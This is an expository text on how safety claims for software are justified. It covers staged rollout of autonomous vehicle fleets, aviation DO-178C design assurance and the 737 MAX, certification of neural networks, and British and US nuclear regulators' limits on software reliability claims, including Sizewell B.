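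One way to lower the early risk is to prepare a weaker claim in case the main one fails. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini call this a fall-back argument in *Doubt in Safety Claims is Inevitable* (2025). In the example with 99% confidence, suppose separate evidence gives 99% confidence that the failure probability is at most one in 100,000 even if the main claim is wrong. The bound on the early risk then falls from one in 100,000 to one in five million. The fall-back claim stops helping after a few hundred thousand failure-free demands, because by then the record is strong evidence against a higher failure probability.

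### Releasing a fleet in stages

The other way to lower the early risk is to start with only a few vehicles. If they operate without accidents, their record justifies a larger fleet, whose record can then justify an even larger one. Bishop and colleagues call this *confidence bootstrapping*. The claim at each stage covers only the near future, for example a 90% chance of no accidents over the next few months.

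Let $P$ be the prior confidence that the vehicle has no dangerous faults, and let $k$ be the amount of future operation as a multiple of past operation. If $a$ is the probability that a faulty vehicle would have got through the past operation without an accident, the probability of getting through the future operation too is

$$\frac{P+(1-P)\,a^{1+k}}{P+(1-P)\,a}$$

The assessor does not know $a$, so the conservative method uses the value that gives the lowest result. This value lies between the extremes, because a very dangerous vehicle would already have had an accident, and a slightly faulty one probably won't have one soon. The table shows the prior confidence needed for different values of $k$.

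| Future operation, as a multiple of past | For a 90% chance of no accident | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 26% | 50% | 86% |
| 1 | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| 3 | 80% | 90% | 98% |
| 10 | 86% | 93% | 99% |
| 100 | 89% | 95% | 99% |

An assessor needs only a weak prior to predict reliability over a short future period. Predicting over a period 100 times as long as the record requires the assessor to be almost as confident before seeing the record as afterwards.

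Bishop and colleagues give the example of a company that is 80% confident its car has at most one accident per 100 million kilometres. Each test car drives 10,000 km a month. A car that meets this target has at most a 1% chance of an accident in the first 100 car-months, so the assessor can treat it as having no dangerous faults over that period. For a 90% chance of no accident, $k$ is 3, and the company can plan as follows.

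| Stage | Cars | Car-months in this stage | Clean car-months before it | Worst-case chance of an accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 20% |
| Month 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 10% |
| Month 3 | 9 | 9 | 4 | 9% |
| Next 4.3 months | 9 | 39 | 13 | 10% |

The first month does not meet the 90% standard because the company has no record yet and must rely entirely on the 80% prior. It would need some other protection for that month, such as a safety driver.

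The benefit of the schedule depends on a stopping rule. Suppose the company grounds every car after the first accident that its software causes, but takes until the end of the month to confirm the cause. The table compares the expected number of accidents under the schedule with the number expected from running 52 cars for one month, which is the same amount of driving. The figures account for the 20% chance that the design is unsafe. An acceptable design would add about 0.004 accidents to each figure.

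| How often each car has an accident if the design is unsafe | Expected accidents, staged | Expected accidents, all at once |
|---|---|---|
| Every month | 0.45 | 10.4 |
| Every 10 months | 0.28 | 1.04 |
| Every 100 months | 0.08 | 0.10 |

Multiplying these figures by the average harm per accident gives the expected harm. Staging prevents most of the harm from a terrible design, but very little from a moderately bad one, which will probably get through the early stages without an accident. Stopping faster also reduces the expected harm. If the company can ground the whole fleet immediately after an accident, at most one accident can occur, and the expected number cannot be much above 0.2 for any design.

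Grounding the fleet after one accident is reasonable because an acceptable car would have only about a one-in-800 chance of an accident in the first 13 car-months. If one happens, the company's worst-case confidence in the design falls from 80% to little more than 1%. The company should define in advance what counts as an accident. Bishop and colleagues would ideally include failures that could have caused one.

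**Growing fleets.** The clean record always supports $k$ times as much driving, but a growing fleet uses that up faster. If a factory adds cars at a constant rate, total driving grows with the square of time. After $t$ clean years, the company can therefore look ahead $h$ years, where

$$(t+h)^2 = (k+1)\,t^2, \quad\text{so}\quad h = \left(\sqrt{k+1}-1\right)t$$

With $k=3$, one clean year supports one more year of operation. With $k=5$, five clean years support another 7.2 years, but doubling production at that point cuts this to 5.8. The company can limit such drops by expanding gradually. In another example with $k=5$, five industrial vehicles operate for two years before a factory starts adding more. If it adds ten a month from the start, the evidence supports only about ten more months of operation. If it adds three a month for the first year and then ten, the supported period never falls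 below 15 months.

All these calculations assume that neither the vehicle nor its surroundings change in a way that matters. Bishop and colleagues expect the method to work for the whole life of a mining truck or factory vehicle, but only for the early months of a car on public roads. A large fleet of acceptably safe cars will eventually have an accident, and the basic method then gives no confidence. Much later, there will have been enough accidents to measure the rate directly. As of 2022, Bishop and colleagues had not yet extended their method to the period in between, when a fleet has had one or two accidents, too few to show whether the design is unsafe or the fleet was unlucky.

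## How aviation certifies software without measuring its failure rate

A new airliner enters service after a few thousand hours of flight tests, enough to support a claimed failure rate of about one per 1,000 hours. But its manufacturer has to satisfy a regulator that each catastrophic failure condition will occur no more than about once in a billion hours. The manufacturer calculates a rate for physical failures, but for software it shows how engineers developed and checked the code.

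In a fly-by-wire airliner, for example, computers control the pitch. They read the pilot's sidestick and the aircraft's sensors, then send commands to the elevators, the surfaces on the tail that raise or lower the nose.

### From hazard to target

Engineers start with a *functional hazard assessment*, which lists the ways a function could go wrong, whatever equipment performs it. Pitch control, for example, could stop working or could move the elevators without a command. Either failure could prevent the aircraft from flying on and landing safely, so the engineers classify both as catastrophic.

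That class sets the permitted failure rate and the software's level of assurance. The effects and limits in the table come from the FAA, and the last three columns come from DO-178C, the software standard that the FAA and its European counterpart accept.

| Class | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour | Software level | Objectives to meet | Code coverage required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | $10^{-9}$ | A | 71 | Modified condition/decision |
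| Hazardous | Serious injury or death of a few people | $10^{-7}$ | B | 69 | Decision |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possible injuries | $10^{-5}$ | C | 62 | Statement |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | $10^{-3}$ | D | 26 | None |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | None | E | 0 | None |

British regulators worked out the strictest limit for Concorde in the 1960s. They estimated about one severe accident per million flight hours and attributed a tenth of those accidents to aircraft systems, which gave a target of one per ten million flight hours for all systems together. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses the same reasoning. EASA admits in *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, the part of its rules for large aircraft that also contains section 25.1309 on system safety, that regulators chose the figure of a hundred catastrophic failure conditions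 "arbitrarily".

The FAA has kept the Concorde numbers because it considers the safety record of aircraft built to them acceptable. It does not treat them as goals for the accident rate, and meeting them is not enough if experience shows that a failure can happen. Under a separate rule, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is.

### Calculating the hardware failures

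The single-failure rule requires more than one computer for pitch control. To find out how many, engineers draw a *fault tree*, a diagram of the combinations of failures that would cause the catastrophe, and calculate the probability of each combination.

Suppose the hardware of each computer fails once in 10,000 hours and an average flight lasts two and a half hours. The chance that two computers both fail on one flight is $(2.5 \times 10^{-4})^2$. Dividing by the length of the flight gives $2.5 \times 10^{-8}$ per hour, 25 times the limit. With three computers, the result is about $6 \times 10^{-12}$ per hour, far below the limit. The engineers then add the sensors, power supplies and hydraulics that the computers depend on to the calculation. They must also look for physical events that could disable several computers at once, such as a fire, a burst tyre or a leak in the bay where the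 computers sit.

The calculation assumes that all three computers were working at take-off. A backup with a hidden fault would leave the aircraft closer to disaster than its crew knew. FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the rule that revised section 25.1309, therefore limits pairs of failures in which one can stay hidden for more than one flight. EASA adopted similar limits in January 2020.

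In an example from the FAA's guidance, a hidden fault arises four times in a million hours and can persist for 1,000 hours, so there is a four-in-1,000 chance that it is present. A second fault has a 2.5-in-10-million chance of occurring on a given flight. Together they have a one-in-a-billion chance of causing the catastrophe, which would satisfy the overall limit. The design still does not comply, because the chance that the hidden fault is present exceeds the limit of one in 1,000.

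Data on component failures are imprecise, so the FAA may accept a result up to three times the catastrophic limit. It is stricter about failures that can occur only in one phase of flight. Manufacturers must calculate the rate of these failures as if every flight lasted one hour, rather than averaging over a longer flight. A fault that occurs once in 400 million landings therefore counts as 2.5 failures per billion hours, regardless of the flight's actual length.

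### A level in place of a rate

The fault tree includes no failure rate for a mistake in the program, which would affect all three computers at once if they run the same software.

For a simple device, the FAA expects engineers to find design errors by inspecting it and testing it exhaustively. For a complex system, it accepts that this may be impossible because nobody can list all its possible states, or impractical because there are too many tests to run. The manufacturer may then use design assurance, which regulators call *development assurance*. This has to be more rigorous for systems whose failure would be more severe.

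Regulators and manufacturers have disagreed about how assurance levels relate to the numerical target. When EASA proposed to list the levels among its safety objectives, Airbus objected that a level is not a safety objective. EASA replied that, for development errors, it translates "extremely improbable" into a level of confidence in the development process, such as Level A. It did not say how much confidence that is, and Level A has no official probability.

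Daniels and Tudor quote DO-178C's warning that developing software to a given level does not imply a failure rate, so engineers cannot put $10^{-9}$ into a fault tree just because the program is Level A. The standard also gives no guidance on predicting reliability from data such as a program's structure or how quickly testers find defects, because the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". This objection applies to predictions from development data, not to the statistics of a properly designed failure-free test.

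SAE International's *ARP4754B Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2023) sets out the aircraft-level process, which links the hazard assessment to the requirements and assurance levels for each system. According to Jama Software's *ARP4754B Explained*, a guide from a company that sells requirements software, the FAA formally recognises only the previous version, ARP4754A, although the FAA's issues lists for early 2026 treat the existing guidance as covering what the agency requires from ARP4754B. EASA published a memorandum on ARP4754B in December 2024.

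A manufacturer can assign lower levels to some parts if the design is redundant. If two independently developed parts would both have to fail to cause a catastrophe, ARP4754A allows one to be Level A and the other Level C, or both to be Level B. This resembles multiplying the two parts' failure probabilities, except that nobody states the probabilities. Both methods assume that the parts fail independently, but separate teams can make the same mistake.

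### What Level A demands

The manufacturer agrees on a plan with the regulator before most of the work begins. Under EASA's *AMC 20-115D* (2017), which accepts DO-178C as a way to comply, the manufacturer must satisfy every objective for the assigned level and keep evidence that it did so. It may propose another method but must show that the method gives an equivalent level of safety.

Suppose the pitch control must prevent a stall, in which the wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift. One requirement might be: "In flight, lower the nose if either angle-of-attack sensor reads too high." Engineers turn this into detailed requirements, which specify the exact threshold, how often to read the sensors and how far to move the elevators. Programmers write code from these, and a compiler translates the code into processor instructions.

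Every step has to be traceable in both directions. Engineers trace each requirement down to the code to find any part that was not implemented. They also trace the code back up to find instructions that don't come from any requirement, since these might do something unexpected in flight. At Level A, they must also check any instructions the compiler added that do not correspond to the source code.

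Reviewers check the requirements, the design and the code. Testers write tests from the requirements rather than from the code, so that they do not repeat any misunderstanding by the programmer. The tests include abnormal inputs, such as a sensor reading outside its possible range. For 30 of the 71 objectives at Level A, someone other than the author must do the checking. If a software tool replaces a human check, the manufacturer may have to qualify the tool.

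Any later change requires developers to analyze which other parts of the program it could affect and to check those parts again. A record of every version ensures that the software on the aircraft is the version that passed the checks.

Level A has only two more objectives than Level B and requires independence for 12 more objectives, yet it stands in for a failure rate 100 times lower. These additions may be worthwhile, but nobody has shown that they make software 100 times more reliable.

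### Modified condition/decision coverage

After running the tests, engineers measure how much of the code the tests exercised. The strictest measure, which Level A requires, is *modified condition/decision coverage*. It requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. The stall requirement has three conditions:

$$\text{lower the nose} = \text{in flight AND (left sensor high OR right sensor high)}$$

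Four tests are enough.

| Test | In flight | Left sensor high | Right sensor high | Lower the nose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in whether the aircraft is flying, and their outcomes differ. The outcomes also differ between tests 1 and 3, where only the left sensor changes, and between tests 3 and 4, where only the right sensor changes.

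The lower levels require less coverage. Test 1 alone could execute every statement, which is enough for Level C. Tests 1 and 2 make the decision come out both true and false, which is enough for Level B. Those two tests would not expose a program that ignored the right sensor, but Test 4 would. Trying every combination would take eight tests here and 1,024 with ten conditions. For ten conditions, modified condition/decision coverage can need as few as 11.

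Tests with full coverage can still miss a serious error. Suppose the programmer wrote the decision so that the program acts only when exactly one sensor reads high. All four tests would pass, but in a real stall both sensors would read high and the program would do nothing. A tester working from the requirement would probably try that case anyway, which is why DO-178C uses coverage to check the tests, not to choose them.

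The requirement itself has a worse problem. If one sensor sticks at a high reading, the program will push the nose down even when there is no stall. Passing all eight possible tests would not prevent this, because the requirement specifies that behavior.

### The evidence for and against

Supporters of design assurance point to its record. Daniels and Tudor found no case in which investigators had attributed the loss of an aircraft in passenger service to DO-178B or DO-178C software failing to implement its requirements. DO-178B dates from 1992, and about 27,000 commercial jets were in service by 2021. If aircraft with such software had flown half a billion hours by then, the zero-failure formula would give an upper bound of six such losses per billion hours, for all the software on an aircraft combined.

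This is strong evidence that the industry has produced very reliable code. It is much weaker evidence about the next program, because the average can stay good even if one new program is bad. It also does not show how much DO-178C contributed, since the same aircraft have redundant equipment, trained pilots and manufacturers with decades of experience. And it leaves out accidents in which the software met its requirements. Daniels and Tudor describe two such accidents, both involving Airbus A320s. At Warsaw in 1993, the software delayed the spoilers and reverse thrust until both main landing gear legs registered the aircraft's weight. At São Paulo in 2007, the spoilers stayed retracted because the pilot had pulled back only one of the two thrust levers.

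Critics object that no study links the assurance levels to failure rates. *Software for Dependable Systems* (National Research Council, 2007) concludes that a better process can lead to better software, but that the correlation is too weak to serve as evidence of dependability. Factory inspectors can test a sample of identical parts and draw conclusions about the rest, but software developers rarely make the same product twice. Even an organisation with an excellent process can produce a seriously flawed program.

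The committee wanted to keep process requirements, which help to show that the installed program is the one that engineers tested. It also wanted developers to state exactly what they claim about a system, preferably in numbers, and to present evidence that outsiders can check for no more than a tenth of the cost of producing it. The maker of the pitch control would then have to explain how its tests support the claim that the aircraft will not dive unexpectedly, rather than just list the objectives it had completed.

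Rushby defends certification against part of the criticism by treating the Level A work as grounds for prior confidence that the software has no dangerous faults. If that confidence is 99%, a fleet has at least a 99% chance of completing its 100 million hours without a dangerous software failure, compared with about 90% for a program known to fail on average once in a billion hours. This reading also fits the FAA's verbal definition of an "extremely improbable" failure as one that nobody expects in the entire life of all aircraft of one type.

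This explains what the levels could mean, but does not establish the 99%. Daniels and Tudor hope that *formal methods*, which use mathematical proof to check software, will strengthen the evidence. They cite a 2018 trial at the University of Warwick in which engineers looked for 48 errors planted in automotive designs. Human reviewers, a commercial tool and a proof-based tool called Modelworks each found all 48. Modelworks also found an error that nobody had planted, and was 60–80% faster. Tudor's company makes Modelworks. Because the human reviewers also found every planted error, the trial is better evidence that Modelworks saves time than that it leaves fewer faults.

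Regulators have not always been willing to rely on design assurance alone. Daniels and Tudor report that EASA told a meeting it would not accept assurance as the only protection against a shared error that could disable all flight controls. It favoured additional protection, such as independently developed software. The FAA took a different view, and EASA never formally issued the draft document behind its position.

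### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing added software called MCAS to the 737 MAX to make the aircraft handle more like earlier 737s at high angles of attack. MCAS adjusted the tail to push the nose down, and it relied on one angle-of-attack sensor at a time. On flights in October 2018 and March 2019, the sensor it was using gave falsely high readings. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total. Daniels and Tudor point out that the software had implemented its requirements correctly.

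The mistake came earlier, in the hazard assessment. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in 2019 that Boeing had classed an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as major. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the movement and correct it with a procedure they already knew. Its simulator tests reproduced the tail movement but not the sensor failure that could cause it. In the accidents, the failed sensor also set off a stall warning and airspeed and altitude alerts, so the pilots had to work out what was wrong while several alarms were active.

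Classing the failure as major set its permitted rate at one in 100,000 hours instead of one in a billion. It also meant that the rule against single failures no longer applied, so Boeing did not have to use a second sensor. More thorough testing of the code would not have helped, because every later step relied on the classification.

The FAA says it is not currently feasible to assign probabilities to crew errors. A manufacturer may assume that the crew will respond correctly to a warning if it is recognisable and the response does not overload them. A National Research Council committee had recommended the opposite in 2007, arguing that if a safety claim depends on what pilots do, the evidence should include the probability that they will do it.

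Even a small chance of crew error can push the crash rate above the limit for catastrophic failures. Suppose a sensor fails once in a million hours and the aircraft then crashes unless the crew reacts correctly. If one crew in 100 fails to do so, the crash rate is one in 100 million hours, ten times the limit. The FAA made a similar estimate after the first MAX crash. It assumed that about one crew in 100 would fail to respond in time, and predicted around 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing did not fix the software.

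Congress instructed the FAA to make manufacturers document failure modes and pilot response times more clearly, and the FAA issued guidance in response in 2024. Under this guidance, manufacturers should consider what happens if the crew reacts late or not at all, consult pilots and human-factors specialists, and identify and justify the assumptions in their analyses. The NTSB had asked for this last step in 2014. These changes would make an assumption like Boeing's easier to notice, but people must still judge whether the assumption is true.

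### Applying the process to trained networks

Suppose a manufacturer wants to replace part of the pitch control with a neural network. The code that runs the network is ordinary software and can meet DO-178C. The difficulty is with the network's *weights*, the millions of numbers learned in training that determine what it does. The table shows where the standard does not work as written and what kind of evidence regulators propose to use instead.

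| What DO-178C expects | Why a trained network does not fit | Proposed replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed requirements from which programmers can write the code | Training on examples sets the weights | Requirements for the data, including the conditions it must cover |
| Code that traces to those requirements | No single weight corresponds to a requirement | Records linking the intended operating conditions to the data and the training |
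| Structural coverage, to expose untested or unintended behaviour | One input can execute nearly every line, since the network mostly multiplies and adds | Tests on separate data, and checks that small changes to an input do not cause large changes in the output |

Tests can achieve structural coverage of the network, but this reveals almost nothing about how the network will behave. Traceability is the more basic problem, because a reviewer cannot point to the weights that implement "lower the nose if either sensor reads too high" and check that they are right. Engineers may also have to repeat most of the verification each time they retrain the network.

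EASA calls its replacement *learning assurance*. In its concept paper of March 2024, it asks developers to define the operating conditions, show that the data represent them, and verify the network after training and again after installing it on the aircraft's hardware. The paper covers systems that assist people or work alongside them, and applies to networks that stop learning before approval. It does not yet cover reinforcement learning, which produces many learned policies. In November 2025 EASA began consulting on its first proposed rules for trustworthy AI in aviation, which build on this work.

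SAE and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, have been developing a more detailed industry standard, ARP6983/ED-324, through a joint committee formed in 2019. It was still a draft in late 2025, and its first edition focuses on networks trained before they enter service. The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* contains principles and plans rather than detailed requirements. It distinguishes systems that have finished learning from those that continue to learn in use, and favours starting with lower-risk applications.

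Learning assurance brings back the problem of demonstrating a low failure rate through testing, which DO-178C avoided. When reviewers cannot check a network's logic against a requirement, more of the argument rests on how the network performs on test data, and the zero-failure formula applies again. If a network makes no mistakes on 300,000 independent, representative test cases, its error rate is at most one in 100,000, with 95% confidence. That rate may be low enough for a system that suggests a route to the pilot, but it is far too high for one that controls the aircraft's pitch.

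A manufacturer could instead limit what the network can do. The network might generate elevator commands, while a simple conventional program blocks any that would take the aircraft outside safe limits. That program would need Level A assurance, and its requirements would have to cover every dangerous command the network might generate, including those that are dangerous only because a sensor has failed.

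## How nuclear regulators limit what may be claimed

A reactor protection system monitors the plant and, when something goes wrong, inserts the control rods and starts the emergency cooling. It may go a year or more without having to act, while a flight controller acts many times a second throughout the flight. This makes the reactor system much easier to test, and nuclear regulators accept numerical claims about its software that aviation regulators do not. However, nuclear regulators limit how strong those claims can be.

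### Testing a system that acts only on demand

To reproduce a demand, engineers choose a fault, such as a coolant pump stopping at full power, and calculate how the reactor's temperatures, pressures and neutron levels would change over the next few minutes. They feed the calculated values into the protection system's inputs and check whether it signals a shutdown in time, which is usually easy to judge. Then they reset the system and run the next test.

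The table applies the zero-failure formula, assuming ten minutes per test on a single test rig.

| Claimed failures on demand | Clean tests, 95% confidence | Time | Clean tests, 99% confidence | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 21 days | 4,600 | 32 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 7 months | 46,000 | 11 months |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 5.7 years | 460,000 | 8.8 years |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 570 years | 46 million | 880 years |

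Testing by demands is faster mainly because it skips the time between them. At one demand a year, a claim of one failure in 10,000 demands means about one failure in 10,000 years. A controller that operates continuously would have to run for 263 million hours without a failure to demonstrate that rate at 95% confidence.

These tests show only whether the system acts when it should. The system can also act when nothing is wrong, and a sudden unnecessary shutdown or valve movement can start an accident. That kind of failure can happen at any moment, so engineers have to estimate its rate per year, and on-demand tests do not help them do that.

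### The British limits

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) considers one failure in 10,000 demands the lowest failure rate that can justifiably be claimed for any single computer-based safety system. This limit appears in its guide for inspectors, *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), and in the 2008 edition. ONR accepts that better software engineering might one day justify claiming a lower rate, and scheduled the guide's next major review for December 2026.

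The limit depends on the system's safety class. Class 1 systems perform the most important safety functions, such as shutting down the reactor. The figures below are failures per demand, or dangerous failures per year for systems that run continuously. The second column gives the IEC 61508 safety integrity level of the development methods that ONR initially expects.

| Class | Development methods | Claim initially acceptable | Strictest claim |
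|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 2 | SIL 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 | SIL 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 |

If an operator's justification for one of these figures is not robust enough, inspectors should accept a claim no better than about three failures in ten demands. Inspectors should also watch for operators who combine several weak claims. If three minor control systems each fail one time in ten and are independent, all three would fail at once only one time in 1,000. ONR normally allows such a group a combined claim of only one in ten, because it is hard to tell whether the systems' software would fail together.

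The justification has two parts, and both must be sound. ONR calls one *production excellence*, which means showing that the developers did good work at every stage from specification to commissioning. They should follow current standards, run a modern quality system and test every function. Before installation, people who did not specify or design the system should check it against its specification. Other people who had no part in making it should devise the on-site tests. For a class 1 reactor system, ONR suggests about 12 months of on-site testing before the plant starts active commissioning. If the developers fell short somewhere, the operator must compensate with extra work aimed at that weakness.

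The other part is *independent confidence-building*, in which a team independent of the suppliers examines the finished product. Where practicable, the team should use different methods from the developers, so that it does not miss the same faults. These methods normally include *static analysis*, which looks for faults in the code without running it. For class 1 systems, either the developers or the independent team should also work backwards from the machine code to the specification, in case the translation from source code introduced an error.

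If the independent team finds many faults, the operator must correct them, go back through the production process to find out whether similar errors remain elsewhere, and repeat enough of the independent checks on the corrected system. This is stricter than counting the faults found and fixed, because many faults are evidence against the developers' methods as well as the program.

### Where statistical testing fits

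ONR highly recommends statistical testing, but only for systems that act on demand. When an operator uses it to justify a safety claim, ONR expects a high confidence level, such as 99%. Showing at that level that a system fails no more than once in 10,000 demands takes about 46,000 tests without a failure. An operator who only needs a best estimate for the plant's risk model can use 50% confidence, which takes about 7,000 tests for the same failure rate. In particular circumstances, ONR may accept a best estimate below one in 10,000 in that model, but not as the claim for the system itself.

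The tests support the rest of the case but cannot replace it. ONR wants the case for software to rest mainly on evidence about how the software was designed and checked, and it cites an international standard that describes software reliability as usually a qualitative measure. In a common position that ONR publishes, nuclear regulators from several countries similarly consider it widely accepted that assessors cannot judge software by verifying and testing the final code alone.

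Much of the work in a statistical test is preparation. Engineers have to establish how often each kind of demand occurs, build the equipment that feeds in the signals, and put the system into the same state before every run. ONR also warns that a protection system often consists of several copies voting together, so engineers who test only one copy have to justify treating the result as evidence about the whole system.

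### Sizewell B

Sizewell B was the first British power reactor with a software-based primary protection system. In a parliamentary answer (Hansard, 1989), the minister Michael Spicer said that the primary system would protect the reactor against all faults, and that a secondary system without computers would protect it against the more likely ones.

The two systems together were allowed no more than one failure in ten million demands. According to ONR's later account, the operator typically reached this figure by combining one failure in 1,000 for the primary system with one in 10,000 for the secondary. Suppose a fairly common fault occurs once a year. If the systems fail independently, both will fail to respond about once in ten million years. For a fault that occurs only once in 10,000 years, the primary system alone gives the same rate. The secondary system did not have to detect these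 rare faults, so it could be much simpler.

The primary system originally had to meet a stricter requirement of at most one failure in 10,000 demands, and the assessors had to decide whether the evidence supported a claim that it did.

Both protection systems had four redundant channels, any two of which could trigger a protective action. Such a system misses a demand only if at least three channels fail. If each channel's hardware failed independently on one demand in 1,000, the system would miss about four in a billion demands. Daly and Orme (1992) reported in *The reliability of the Sizewell 'B' reactor protection system* that the claims for both systems were limited by common-mode failure rates rather than by random hardware failures. Engineers had assigned these rates to allow for one cause disabling several channels.

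In 1991, according to Hansard's *Sizewell B*, the government told Parliament that the nuclear inspectorate would not let the operator, Nuclear Electric, use the software without an acceptable safety case. The inspectorate wanted excellent production, an independent assessment of the design, and comprehensive testing. Westinghouse supplied the software, and Nuclear Electric reviewed and analysed it extensively.

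Analysts then examined the code with a set of static analysis tools called MALPAS. *The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell 'B' Primary Protection System* (Ward, 1993) describes this work, which was retrospective because the developers had not written the code with such an analysis in mind. Littlewood called it the largest analysis of its type ever attempted, but noted that it fell short of complete verification. Some of the more complex parts of the code, where a reviewer would most want help, could not be analysed.

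*Dynamic testing of the primary protection system* (Tooley and Stokes, 1992) described a test programme planned for the second half of 1992, with a representative set of the equipment and a test harness from Rolls-Royce and Associates. The testing before licensing was intensive, but as Littlewood pointed out, the test cases did not occur in the same proportions as real demands. Nobody could therefore use the number of successful tests in the zero-failure formula.

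Only expert judgement remained, and the consensus was that the evidence supported a claim of one failure in 1,000 demands but not one in 10,000. This made the primary system's claimed protection ten times weaker, but a re-examination of the wider safety case showed that the plant could tolerate it.

Engineers ran a proper statistical test only after the plant was licensed. Littlewood reported in 2000 that the system handled about 46,000 test demands without a failure, which would support the original requirement at 99% confidence. But in their 2022 reply to Daniels and Tudor, he and Strigini said the statistical testing had demonstrated no better than one failure in 1,000 demands. The weaker claim is safer to repeat, and it is the one the licence relied on.

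The figure of one in ten million always depended on the hard-wired secondary system. No test could have confirmed it directly, since that would have taken 30 million simulated demands on both systems together. The safety case relied instead on the claim that the two systems were unlikely to fail on the same demand, because the secondary system was simple and used a different kind of hardware. Multiplying their failure probabilities was still a judgement, since a shared misunderstanding of what happens in some accident, for example, could have affected both designs.

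ONR still follows this pattern. If a function must fail less than once in 10,000 demands, ONR expects a second system that is simple and hardware-based. It may accept two different computer-based systems as a special case, after an independent assessment of everything that could make them fail together. But despite significant research, ONR considers it an open question whether anyone can show that two complex programs are independent enough to justify multiplying their claimed failure probabilities.

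### The American approach

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does not set a maximum failure rate for protection software. Its rules require quality and independence, partly through standards from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). In December 2025 the NRC proposed adopting the 2018 edition of the main standard in *Incorporation by Reference of Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers Standard 603-2018* (2025). The NRC recognises that a design fault can survive good development and testing, so it also asks what would happen if the software failed.

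The NRC's *Guidance for Evaluation of Defense in Depth and Diversity* (2024) contains the agency's current instructions to its reviewers. *Defense in depth* means several layers of protection, so that an accident harms the public only if all of them fail. Diversity is meant to prevent one mistake from defeating several layers.

Suppose a plant replaces its old shutdown equipment with four identical digital units. The applicant first looks for faults that could disable all four, then assumes that such a fault strikes during each event in the plant's accident analysis, such as a loss of outside power. The applicant has three main ways to deal with the result:

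- **Rule the failure out.** The digital system may contain different designs that can each do the job, or it may be simple enough to test completely.
- **Provide another means of protection.** This could be a separate shutdown system, or operators acting by hand if they have time. The equipment can be of a lower safety grade if it is good enough for the job.
- **Show that the consequences are acceptable.** For events that a plant should expect in its lifetime, any release of radiation must stay within 10% of the dose guidelines. For rarer accidents it must stay within the guidelines themselves.

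Very few systems are simple enough to test completely, because the NRC asks for every combination of inputs in every possible sequence. A device with three sensors that each give one of 4,096 readings has about 69 billion combinations. Testing them all at 1,000 a second would take more than two years, and testing every pair of successive combinations would take billions of years.

Whatever the applicant shows about the automatic system, the control room normally needs separate displays and controls that the same fault is unlikely to disable. Operators can use these to shut down and cool the reactor by hand. The displays and controls need not be hard-wired, and the applicant may propose an equally safe alternative.

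The NRC made this policy more flexible in 2023. An applicant can now use the plant's risk model to show that a common-cause failure contributes too little risk to need a diverse backup. This brings probability back into the argument, but the NRC warns its reviewers that some risk models omit the details of digital equipment and the links between systems. The agency has also been collecting better data. *Operating Experience Data Analysis for Digital Instrumentation and Control System Reliability* (Liu and Ma, 2026) describes work for the agency on using plant records to estimate the reliability of digital components. In March 2026 the agency released drafts of *Protecting Against Hazards from Common Causes in Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems*.

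Even the older method contains an unstated judgement about probability. The NRC classes common-cause software failures as "beyond design-basis" events, a category for accidents that regulators consider too unlikely to warrant the full design requirements. Applicants can therefore analyse them with realistic assumptions rather than the usual pessimistic ones. Reviewers must also judge whether two systems are different enough. The NRC has a method for scoring diversity, but nobody has benchmarked it, and the agency tells reviewers not to rely on it alone.

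### Does the British limit have a basis?

The limit of one failure in 10,000 is arguably a convention. ONR supports it by citing international guidance, a standard and a 1998 study group report, and describes it as the best that anyone can justify with current techniques. ONR does not derive it from the failure records of nuclear software. An ONR research summary concluded that no single method is sufficient to estimate software reliability accurately, so it is hard to see how anyone could have measured the right limit.

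The figure also takes little account of differences between systems. The same limit applies to a few lines of code that compare a temperature with a threshold and to 100,000 lines that calculate the state of a whole reactor. Littlewood and Strigini called it absurd to apply one limit of this kind to every system. ONR also uses the same figure for one failure in 10,000 demands and one dangerous failure in 10,000 years, although engineers can test the first claim in a year and have no practical way to test the second.

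Ten test rigs could complete the 460,000 tests needed to demonstrate a rate of one failure in 100,000 demands, and they could do so in under 11 months, so the limit is not simply based on how much testing is feasible.

A better argument for a limit of about this size starts from Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini's calculation of the effect of doubt. If an assessor is 99% confident that a system fails on one demand in 100,000, but thinks it might fail on one in 100 if the test or the requirements are wrong, the average failure probability is about 1.1 in 10,000. More tests of the same kind would not remove doubt about whether they were the right tests. This supports caution, but the appropriate limit depends on the assessor's doubts, and a very simple system might justify a claim of a lower failure probability.

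Defenders of the limit can also point to its effect on designers. Without it, a company that needed a failure rate of one in ten million demands could claim that rate for a single program by arguing that its developers had been very careful. Under the limit, the company has to add another means of protection, which helps if the program turns out to be much worse than anyone believed. Suppose the program fails on one demand in 100. A plant that relied on it alone would be unprotected that often. If a separate hardware system fails independently on one demand in 10,000, a plant with both is unprotected on only one demand in a million.

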